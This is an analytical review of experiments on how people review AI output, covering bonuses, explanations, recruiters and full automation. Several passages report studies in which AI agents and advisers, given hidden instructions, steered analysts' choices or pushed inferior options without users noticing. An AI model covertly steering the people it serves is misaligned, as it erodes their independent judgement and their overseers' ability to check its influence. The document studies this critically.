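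Even a reviewer who knows exactly how reliable the AI is may do better by accepting its answer. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a person who earns γ for a correct answer, loses β for a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ on solving a case independently. The person should accept the AI's answer if

P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − λ/(γ + β).

If a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and avoiding the effort is worth 1 penny, the last term is about 17 percentage points. A person who is right 80% of the time should then accept the answers of an AI that is right only 70% of the time.

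Holstein and colleagues tried to offset this with a bonus for solving cases independently. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. The second earned 3 pence for every correct answer, plus a 3 pence bonus if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The third group's bonus was 6 pence, but only for images on which the AI had low confidence.

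| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer of the AI's answers outright but hardly changed accuracy. With a bonus on every image, many people collected the money by choosing to solve the image themselves and then entering the AI's answer. Holstein and colleagues report the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but each is about a tenth of a standard deviation between groups of 60 people, which is well within what chance would ordinarily produce.

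The targeted bonus looked most useful on images where people tend to do better than the AI, with accuracy of 57%, compared with 50% without a bonus. The bonus also made the work more demanding, and people finished fewer images. An employer who copied the scheme would need an AI whose stated confidence was reliable and have to watch for reviewers who only pretend to work independently.

### Attitudes to AI as a predictor

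The published version of *Bias in the Loop* (2026) calls attitudes to AI the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. The coefficients in Beck's dissertation imply that people with below-average enthusiasm for AI missed about 27% of the wrong figures and rejected 35% of the right ones, while both rates were about 33% for people with above-average enthusiasm.

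The same coefficients don't support calling attitudes the "strongest" factor. The fastest quarter of participants missed about 41% of errors, compared with 28% for everyone else, a gap twice as large as the one for attitudes. One of the differences between ethnic groups was also larger. Beyond the fastest quarter, extra time made little difference, which may be why the researchers found almost no correlation between time and accuracy overall. Some of the fast group may have approved figures reflexively, though others may have been skimming whether they approved a figure or rejected it.

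The sceptics' higher accuracy also depends on how often the AI was wrong. Four of the seven figures were wrong, which favours people who reject a lot. If the AI had been wrong in fewer than about a quarter of cases, and everyone had rejected correct and wrong figures at the same rates as before, the enthusiasts would have been more accurate, though they would still have missed more errors.

Believing that the AI is reliable could lead people to check less. Lijo tested this on a language model that checked drafts against company filings. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when given the true rate. People may behave differently. Beck and colleagues did not manipulate attitudes, so something else about the sceptics could explain their results.

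The one attempt to change what participants thought of the AI had no effect. Participants who saw the AI get its first three suggestions wrong did no better or worse on the remaining seven than those who saw it get the first three right. As in the heart-sound experiment, nobody told participants the right answers, so the early errors could have made them warier only if they had noticed the errors themselves.

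### Changing the form or the reviewers

A designer can equalise the effort by making rejection easier or acceptance harder. The experiment tested the first option by letting some people reject a figure without typing a correction, so either answer took one click. These people caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The experiment didn't test the second option, such as requiring reviewers to click on the table cell that supports a figure before accepting it. That step would slow down every case, but it would at least require the reviewer to find the evidence.

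Beck and colleagues recommend that one group of people judge the figures and another correct those the first group rejects. They did not test this arrangement, but their results allow a rough estimate of the extra work. If 50 of 1,000 figures were wrong, then at the rates in the experiment the first group would reject 36 of the wrong figures and about 360 of the right ones, so the second group would have to check nearly 400 figures to fix 36. If the first group had to type the corrections, it would reject about 34 wrong figures and 295 right ones. Separating the jobs would thus catch two or three more errors but cause about 65 more needless rejections. The numbers should be much lower when the tables are less confusing than BlackBerry's. A needless rejection would also do less damage with separate jobs, because the second person could restore the AI's figure, whereas a reviewer working alone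 might replace a right figure with a wrong one.

Employers could also choose their reviewers. Beck and colleagues suggest measuring attitudes in advance and recruiting a varied group, and they warn that AI researchers who check AI output themselves may be too trusting. Hiring only sceptics would be crude, since applicants could easily guess which answers the employer wanted. Testing how well people tell planted errors from correct figures is more direct, but it would take far more than the four errors in this experiment. Beck and colleagues did not test selection by measured performance, and crowd workers who check ten tables for a small fee may differ from employees whose manager can see their results every month.

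## Analysts and proposal screeners given the AI's reasons

The people who checked emissions figures saw only the AI's number. A language model can also explain its recommendation in writing. A fluent explanation may lead reviewers to accept a bad recommendation, although many designers assume that explanations help. The best evidence comes from two experiments, one with people who screened proposals for a competition and one with professional data analysts. Much of the work in both involved judgement calls with no agreed right answer.

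### What reasons should do when the AI is wrong

The case for explanations is that they give the reviewer something to check. If the software that misreads a $240 invoice as $1,240 also cites the line marked "total" as its source, the clerk can check that line and see the error. Explanations should therefore lead reviewers to accept more right recommendations and fewer wrong ones, raising the catch rate and lowering the false override rate.

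The case against explanations starts with how language models produce them. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues point out in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* that the same text-generation process produces both the recommendation and the reasons, so the reasons are a plausible story rather than a record of how the model reached its answer. A model can write a convincing case for a wrong answer as well as a right one. If reasons persuade reviewers without helping them tell the two apart, reviewers will accept more recommendations, both right and wrong, and the catch rate will fall along with the false override rate.

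Both sides expect more agreement when the AI is right and differ only about what happens when it is wrong, so an experiment that measures agreement alone can't show which side is correct.

A reason can be useful even if it is not how the model reached its answer. The clerk needs to know what is on the "total" line, whether or not the software used it. It matters more that the reviewer can check the reason faster than they could judge the whole case. A reviewer can easily check "this project has no prototype" against the application, but not "this project is not good enough to be worth a judge's time." People also have to want the explanation. In Alex Chan's study of loan decisions, as described by Harvard's D^3 Institute, people readily used an AI's predictions but were less eager to see explanations when fairness conflicted with their financial interest.

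### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

MIT Solve runs competitions for technology projects with a social purpose. Its staff normally reject about half the applications before outside judges see the rest. Lane and colleagues chose 48 proposals at random from a 2024 competition on health equity and recruited 228 people to screen them. The screeners were 72 staff, judges or other associates of MIT Solve and 156 students or recent graduates.

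GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal on five criteria, and failing any one was enough for rejection. MIT Solve's screeners regarded three criteria as objective: whether the project had at least a prototype, whether it addressed the competition's question, and whether it used technology. They regarded the other two as subjective: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough for an outside judge to read.

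Each person worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, a recommendation alone, and a recommendation with written reasons. A timer was set to two and a half minutes per proposal. The table shows how often their answers matched the AI's, which they had not seen in the "No AI" condition.

| AI's recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
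| Fail on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All recommendations | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The bare recommendation accounted for most of the increase in agreement. Reasons clearly increased agreement further only when the AI rejected a proposal on a subjective criterion, by about 12 points (p = 0.006). This fits the view that reasons persuade, since they had the most influence where screeners could check them least. But the reasons may also have helped screeners by pointing out real weaknesses, since a bare "fail" on quality gives them very little information.

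To choose between these explanations, we need to know whether the decisions improved. Agreement with the AI is a poor measure of this, because Lane and colleagues had made the AI strict enough to reject more than half of the proposals, as MIT Solve wanted. It passed 42%, while screeners without AI passed 68%. The researchers therefore compared the screeners' choices with the ratings of outside judges.

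The results of the proposal-screening study changed between versions of the paper. In the early version, screeners given AI recommendations without reasons chose better proposals than screeners given reasons or screeners without AI. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that both AI groups did better than people without AI across 3,002 decisions, and that reasons brought no further improvement. The 2026 version, quoted in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, again finds that recommendations without reasons improved decisions and that recommendations with reasons did not. It is therefore unclear whether reasons did harm, but no version found that they helped.

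The additional rejections didn't improve the quality of the decisions, which suggests that the reasons persuaded screeners to reject roughly as many good proposals as bad ones. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the 2026 version, states that reasons substantially increased the rejection of proposals that a panel of four experts wanted to advance. These mistakes are serious at this stage because a rejected proposal is out of the competition, whereas the judges can still turn down a weak one that passes. However, the benchmark is itself a matter of opinion, and 48 proposals is a small sample.

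MIT Solve's associates were as easily influenced by the AI's rejections as the students were. By contrast, in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study of a dermatology tool that explained its diagnoses, the effect faded with clinical training. A trained clinician may be able to check an explanation against the patient's skin, but experience with a competition offers no similar test of whether an idea is "good enough". Lane and colleagues also counted anyone affiliated with MIT Solve, including financial sponsors, as an expert, so their measure of expertise may reflect familiarity with the organisation more than skill.

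The researchers recorded mouse clicks in three of the four sessions and concluded that closer engagement with the AI's rejections on objective criteria led to more overrides. When the AI gave reasons for such a rejection, a 2.7-fold increase in clicks was associated with 33% higher odds of passing the proposal, relative to the same association among screeners without AI. The link was not significant when the AI gave no reasons. When the AI rejected a proposal on a subjective criterion without giving reasons, more clicks were associated with more agreement with the AI.

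People who already disagreed with the AI may have searched the application for grounds to pass it, as the researchers suggest, so the clicks don't show that looking more closely caused the overrides. An override can also be a mistake. The finding is a reason to test whether closer reading helps, but rewarding reviewers for clicking would probably increase clicks without improving decisions.

### An agent whose opinions came from a coin flip

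Lane and colleagues could at least compare the screeners' decisions with those of judges. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported an experiment on choices with no right answer. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused an outcome, to analyse data with Claude Code. The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advice service. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it.

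The analysts had to make four analytical choices and then a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Direct comparison with statistical adjustment |
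| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count for more |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

For each participant and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the participants did not know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article, explains that a hidden prompt told the agent to argue for its side honestly, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

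The board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3–4%. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to change what the board should do.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical choices. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so they would have matched it 50% of the time if it had no influence. About 86% of people chose a given option when the agent favoured it, and about 14% chose that option when the agent favoured the other. This difference of 72 percentage points means that, unless some people deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested, about seven in ten choices would have gone the other way if the coin had landed differently.

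Yield per hectare is a sensible measure if land is scarce, and yield per unit of cost is sensible if money is. An analyst who followed the agent to either one made no error in the ordinary sense, so there were no wrong recommendations to catch and the catch rate is undefined. The coin flips show how much the agent, rather than the analyst, determined the choice.

They also don't prove that the analysts approved reflexively. An analyst can think through a good argument for yield per hectare and accept it, and might have accepted a good argument for yield per unit of cost just as thoughtfully. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. In either case, people who hear only one side of a question can come to accept that side, however carefully they think.

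### The final recommendation and the analysts' own accounts

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and uncertain. Its support for an option raised the share of participants who recommended it by 17 points (p = 0.069), and the true effect could plausibly be zero or twice as large. But the agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, its randomly assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Once an analyst had chosen a measure, a method, the farms and the weights, the resulting estimate and the board's threshold largely determined the advice. A manager who reviewed only the recommendation would be too late to influence those choices.

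After the task, participants remembered most of their choices accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The 77% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The agent made the best honest case for each option, so its arguments were probably the standard ones, and an analyst who had chosen the same option alone might have given them too. The near-verbatim answers are harder to explain this way. People asked to justify a statistical method normally talk about the method, so the 15% figure doesn't show that they were hiding anything. But a manager who read these justifications would learn little about the agent's influence. Reviewers who are required to write down their reasons may likewise record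 the AI's reasons rather than their own.

### How strong the evidence is

The study's main strength is that coin flips decided which option the agent favoured, so differences between analysts can't explain the 72-point effect. KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This could matter for a borderline result such as the 17-point effect, but it is unlikely to explain the 72-point effect.

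It is less clear how far the result extends beyond this experiment. *Everything but the Software* (2026), a case study of software development with AI, notes that the experiment covered one task and one model, whose preferences the researchers had deliberately strengthened. An ordinary agent may argue less persistently for its preferred method, but it might also push most of its users the same way, whereas the coin flips spread the agent's influence evenly between the options.

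Eleven other analysts did the task without the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of their analyses (about six of 11) and 6% of those done with the agent (about three of 50). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

These differences are too large to be due to chance, but the 11 had chosen to work without AI. They may have been less skilled at programming, less interested in the task, or more inclined to use slower methods, any of which could explain part of the gap. If the agent did prevent serious flaws, an employer would have a good reason to use it despite its influence on judgement calls. The study gives stronger evidence about the agent's effect on independence than about its effect on correctness.

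### Why a second opinion may not help

Organisations often commission a second analysis to check an important result. Suppose analysts working without AI would split evenly on each of the four choices. Two of them would make the same four choices about 6% of the time. If both used an agent with the same preferences and followed it 86% of the time, they would agree on any one choice about 76% of the time and on all four about 33% of the time. The cooperative's board might take this agreement as confirmation, although it came mostly from the shared agent. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such a false consensus.

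Inspecting a single analysis won't reveal the problem either. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), a paper on bias in data analysis by AI agents, observes that reviewers ordinarily check whether an analysis is valid given the choices behind it, but often can't tell whether someone picked those choices from many alternatives because they supported a preferred conclusion. In the farming study, a reviewer could confirm that every calculation was correct and still not know that the opposite recommendation was equally defensible.

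An agent can also persuade people to choose an option that is plainly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people discussed everyday decisions with an AI adviser. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote an option designed to be inferior. These advisers shifted preferences towards the inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, and more than three-quarters of participants still called the advisers helpful. The experiment shows that people can discuss a bad recommendation with an AI without noticing what is wrong with it, but it doesn't show how much the advisers' arguments added, because no group received a bare recommendation.

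### Is review incoherent when the AI does the analysis?

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue more generally against human review, using policing as their example. They think oversight is workable when a narrow system produces, say, a score for someone's risk of reoffending. The officer adds information that the system lacks and decides whether the score makes sense in context, without having to check how the system calculated it.

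A general-purpose model that summarises evidence or writes an assessment does the officer's analysis for them. Relins and Birks argue that the officer can find an error in the model's output only by already knowing the correct analysis or working it out independently. If the officer already knows it, the model's work was redundant; otherwise, checking properly means repeating the work that the model was supposed to save. Police forces therefore can't have both the full savings and meaningful review, and Relins and Birks call the attempt to have both "incoherent". They want forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have evaluated them on specific police tasks.

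The argument is strongest for omissions. Suppose a case file takes two hours to read, and a model's summary of it contains 15 claims with page references. An officer can look up all 15 in perhaps a quarter of an hour and find any that are invented or distorted. But the officer has to read the file to find a witness statement that the summary left out, because no page reference leads to it. Omissions can be serious in police work, and Relins and Birks rightly stress that a summary can mislead even if every statement in it is true.

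For other errors, checking can be much easier than doing the work, and the argument omits this. The officer who looks up the 15 claims saves an hour and three-quarters and still gets a real, though partial, review. An expert can also recognise a flawed method without carrying out the right one. If the time saved depends on how thorough the review is, a police force faces a difficult but coherent choice.

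In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science test from a company's hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output. They were able to review it, but doing so slowed them down, as Relins and Birks would predict, and they finished less of the test. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the study can't show that delegating caused the invalid work.

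Relins and Birks are also too optimistic about narrow systems. The AI in the heart-sound experiment gave a one-word verdict on a well-defined task, and the physicians still gave up correct answers when it was wrong. Relins and Birks also warn that more persuasive models may be less reliable, citing a study by Hackenburg and colleagues with nearly 77,000 participants, in which training and prompting that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. That is a good reason to distrust a model tuned to persuade, but it doesn't show that the more convincing of two reports by the same model is the less accurate one.

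In the farming study, a second analyst who repeated the cooperative's analysis with different defensible choices would get a different answer without finding an error. The policing argument doesn't cover this difficulty, because Relins and Birks assume that a reviewer who repeated the whole analysis would find the error. To review a judgement call, a person needs to know what the alternatives were and how much they matter.

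### Asking first and arguing both sides

*Everything but the Software* reports two remedies suggested in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the company's account of the farming study. The agent could ask for the expert's view before giving its own, or make the best case for each option. Lane and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI should offer several perspectives on subjective criteria, and some of their screeners wanted to form an opinion before seeing the AI's. Neither experiment tested these remedies.

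Asking first is a form of cognitive forcing, which had mixed results in medicine and teaching. The farming study hints at how it might work for judgement calls. Some participants had already taken a side before the agent gave its view. According to 新智元, about 60% of them changed their minds when the agent disagreed, and they were 53 percentage points more likely to switch than when it agreed. An early opinion therefore gave only limited protection against the agent's influence. However, these participants had not recorded a formal judgement, and the researchers had not randomly assigned who took a side early.

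Having the agent argue both sides deals more directly with the problem that the analysts heard only one. It could still fail if the agent writes a better case for one option, or if people favour whichever case they read first. An experimenter could test this by randomising the order of the two cases and measuring how much of the 72-point effect remains.

As a related remedy, researchers have tested showing people the decisions that an agent made without being asked. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises two studies, one from the University of Washington and one from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. Users deferred to the agent less and considered more alternatives, but the work took more time or effort. Neither study involved real stakes, compared the method with asking questions first, or covered coding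 agents, whose plans already show users some of these choices.

*Everything but the Software* makes another untested proposal, that people record the alternatives and their own reasons before they accept an agent's recommendation. Turner wants agents to state their choices, and wants to know how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. For the cooperative, the four analytical choices give only 16 combinations, so an agent could quickly run them all. If 15 of the 16 estimates were above the board's threshold, the agent's preferences would hardly matter. If only eight were, the analyst could show the board which choices made the difference and ask whether it cared more about land or money.

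## Recruiters with a good and a poor AI: whether to keep the reviewer

A better AI makes fewer mistakes, but its reviewers may stop looking for them. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, modelled this trade-off mathematically and tested it on professional recruiters. They did about as well with an AI right 75% of the time as with one right 85% of the time. Dell'Acqua concluded that an employer may sometimes get better decisions from a worse AI, because it keeps people attentive. Jason Collins, who writes about behavioural science, concluded instead from the same figures that the employer should remove the recruiters.

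### Why a better AI can lower joint accuracy

In the model, a recruiter decides whether to hire a candidate, who is either suitable or not. The AI gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1, and suitable candidates tend to score higher. The AI's precision, a, determines how well the scores separate the two kinds of candidate. At a = 1 the score is worthless, and as a grows the score approaches certainty. If a share p of all candidates is suitable, the probability that a candidate with score s is suitable is

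P = sᵃ⁻¹p / [sᵃ⁻¹p + (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)].

In the model, the recruiter can follow the score without effort or spend effort C examining the application, which always reveals the right answer. If a correct decision is worth 1, examining is worthwhile only when P lies between C and 1 − C. This applies Holstein's rule for accepting an AI's answer to someone who is always right after making an effort. A more precise AI pushes P towards 0 or 1, so the recruiter examines fewer applications and misses some errors among the rest. The table shows the result when half of the candidates are suitable and C is 0.1.

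| Accuracy of the AI alone | Applications examined | Accuracy of recruiter and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 98.4% |
| 95% | 16% | 99.1% |

As the AI improves, joint accuracy falls and then recovers. The recruiter behaves sensibly throughout. When the AI improves from 75% to 85%, the effort saved is worth about five times as much to the recruiter as the accuracy lost. But only the recruiter benefits from the saved effort, while the errors harm the employer.

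The model's weak point is its assumption that effort always leads to the right answer. This implies that a recruiter working hard without AI would be perfect, and that even unjustified distrust of the AI can only improve decisions. Dell'Acqua made the assumption to keep the mathematics simple and expects a dip to remain if effort improves accuracy without guaranteeing the right answer. But if the AI is better than a recruiter who is trying hard, extra effort may just lead the recruiter to override it wrongly more often.

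### The test with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired the recruiters on a freelance platform at their usual rates, which averaged $40 an hour, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people from an OECD survey that had tested their mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

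The recruiters worked with no AI or with a poor, good or perfect one, and their instructions gave the AI's accuracy. They received feedback on 12 practice applications, eight of which came with the AI's recommendation. The results below cover the other 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The last two rows are estimates from the published averages.

| | No AI | Poor AI | Good AI | Perfect AI |
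|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | – | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the recruiters | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Errors corrected, per 100 applications | – | 24 | 8 | 0 |
| Errors introduced, per 100 applications | – | 23 | 18 | 15 |

The one-point difference in accuracy between recruiters with the poor AI and those with the good AI could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The claim that the poor AI led to better decisions rests on a second measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence on a ten-point scale. Recruiters with the poor AI scored about 0.2 points higher on this measure, a borderline result (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

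The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't show that the good AI made recruiters less attentive. Recruiters with the good AI took about as long as those with no AI, while those with the poor AI took ten seconds longer. The strongest sign of reduced attention is that experienced recruiters spent about three seconds less on each application with the good AI than with no AI, but this too could be chance. Dell'Acqua attributes most of the poor AI's benefit to experienced recruiters. They gained three points of accuracy from it and the others gained almost nothing, though the groups are too small to establish that this difference is real.

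The last two rows of the table imply that recruiters corrected about 95% of the poor AI's errors but only half of the good AI's. Part of that gap may come from differences in the AIs' mistakes rather than in the recruiters' attention. The better AI may have been wrong mainly about candidates whom a person would also misjudge. A fairer test would show both groups the same errors and vary only what they were told about the AI.

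### Collins's objection

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that a company could have had 85% accuracy by always following the good AI, but had 74% with the recruiters. According to the paper's figures, for every 100 applications, the recruiters corrected about eight of the good AI's errors and introduced about 18 of their own. With the poor AI, their corrections and mistakes cancelled out. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time overrode 15% of its recommendations. Collins therefore wants to remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of finding ways to keep them attentive.

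Collins also doubts that the effect of AI quality on accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the good AI more favorably and gave it a higher percentage, so recruiters may have responded to the description. That would be a reason to change the wording rather than buy a worse AI. Recruiters with the good AI did two points better than recruiters with none, though that difference could also be due to chance. Collins quotes a popular account, from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which wrongly says they did worse.

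### When combinations beat both partners

The recruiters working alone were less accurate than either AI, and combining a person with a more accurate AI usually gives less accurate results than using the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but when the person was the stronger one, the combination did better than the person alone.

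Two of the experiments used the same set-up and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so a company would have done better using only the AI. In the other, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

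Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose between fixed options but gained 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image, although a gain that size could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, so the average loss mostly reflects the kind of review discussed here.

That loss varies with the experiments included. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing advanced AI, notes that the 2022–23 experiments alone showed no overall effect. In the 2026 update on generative AI, the loss shrank from 0.35 to 0.20 standard deviations when Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outlying experiments.

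Reviews of medical studies are less conclusive. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in the medical journal JAMA that cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. In that review, physicians with AI outperformed neither the AI alone nor the better of physician and AI working separately. The essay argues from this that physicians may soon make AI's results worse, but the review's failure to find a benefit is not evidence of harm.

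Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians with a language model did not always beat the model alone, but called the evidence highly uncertain. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation from September 2026, found no significant difference between physicians with AI and the AI alone, but was too small to rule out a large advantage for either.

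The experiments may also underestimate what reviewers could learn to do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants were told the right answers. Where the AI explained itself and participants got no feedback, human–AI combinations lost 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback they gained 0.30, though the true effect could be zero. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain the contrast. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did get feedback, but eight practice cases with an AI that is wrong 15% of the time would typically include only one error.

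### More willing users and less accurate predictions

An organisation may keep a reviewer because people would otherwise refuse to use the algorithm. Sele and Chugunova (2024) measured this effect and the accuracy lost by keeping a reviewer in *Putting a human in the loop*. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a mathematics test. Participants saw a short profile of each student and chose whether to get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. They knew the two sources were equally accurate. Some participants had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it.

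Participants who had to submit the model's estimates unchanged chose the model 66% of the time. Letting participants adjust the estimates raised that share by seven percentage points. It also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile ranks (p = 0.04), because the adjustments made the estimates slightly less accurate on average.

Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not approving them reflexively. But they changed the worst quarter of estimates less often than the others (60% against 64%) and by smaller amounts. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake". More attention might not have helped, because participants saw the same profile that the model used. An estimate is usually far off because a student did surprisingly well or badly for someone with that profile, and participants could not have known this from the screen.

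### Four premises of the case for full automation

The JAMA essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argues that, in medicine generally, once an AI is consistently better than physicians, a physician who checks its work will make the results worse, so the AI should act alone. The essay predicts that AI could be ready to do so in some clinical workflows by 2030. Two of the co-authors have a commercial interest, since Neal Khosla runs a health AI company and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians hold that AI should support physicians and not replace their judgement.

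A test in which the AI alone scores higher than the AI with a reviewer justifies removing the reviewer only if four further premises hold:

1. Average accuracy is the right measure.
2. The test cases resemble future cases.
3. Reviewers add only noise.
4. Someone remains answerable for the decisions.

Unlike average accuracy, the net-benefit formula weights errors by how much harm they do. The recruiters with the good AI introduced more than twice as many errors as they corrected, so keeping them would make sense only if the errors they corrected were, on average, more than twice as harmful as the ones they introduced.

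Weighting errors by their severity doesn't necessarily justify keeping the reviewer, though. Sele and Chugunova's participants were worst at correcting the largest errors. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and can override an algorithm's recommendation. The researchers found similar results when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

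The second premise fails when conditions change. Dell'Acqua mentions websites that help applicants get their résumés past screening software. An AI that was 85% accurate on honest applications could do much worse once applicants learned what raises its scores, and its past accuracy wouldn't reveal the drop. The essay's comparison with chess, where AI alone now beats the best teams of people and AI, is weak because the rules of chess don't change and both players can see the whole board.

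A reviewer protects against such changes only by noticing them. The physicians who classified heart sounds mostly did not notice that their AI was getting worse. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people and AI together did no better than the AI alone on cases unlike those it was trained on. The risk that conditions will change is therefore a strong reason to regularly check a sample of decisions against the correct answers, but a weaker reason to have someone approve each decision.

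The third premise, that reviewers add only noise, is true of many reviewers but not all. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a strict judge would not look better for releasing fewer people. They could not observe what detained defendants would have done, so they estimated it from the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Overrides raised the misconduct rate, which includes missed court dates and new crimes, by 2.4 percentage points on average. The algorithm did better than 90% of judges, and nearly 70% of judges would have done better by overriding it at random.

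The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seem to have used relevant information that it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The two groups had similar years of experience, so a court could not identify the good judges by seniority and would have to measure the results of each judge's overrides. Child-protection staff who corrected faulty scores also had information that the algorithm lacked.

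Reviewers who are less accurate than the AI can still contribute if they make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which combining the independent diagnoses of people and AI models gave more accurate results than either produced alone. This could not have happened if the people's answers were random. The recruiters' judgements might also have been useful as one vote among several, even though giving the recruiters the final decision lowered accuracy.

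Answerability is a reason to keep the reviewer only if the reviewer takes responsibility. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges could share the blame for mistakes with the algorithm. A reviewer's signature can therefore make it unclear who is responsible. Under full automation, an organisation can still make someone answerable for the system's error rate and give them the authority to switch it off, but it has to do so deliberately.

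Legitimacy is a separate issue from accuracy, because people may reasonably want a person to hear their case even if this makes decisions somewhat less accurate. Sele and Chugunova's participants said how often a person should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, and their average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). They may not have known that their adjustments had made the predictions worse. If the reviewer approves everything reflexively, applicants get only the appearance of a hearing. An organisation could instead let the AI decide and have a person fully review the case of anyone who objects, which would concentrate reviewers' time on disputed cases.

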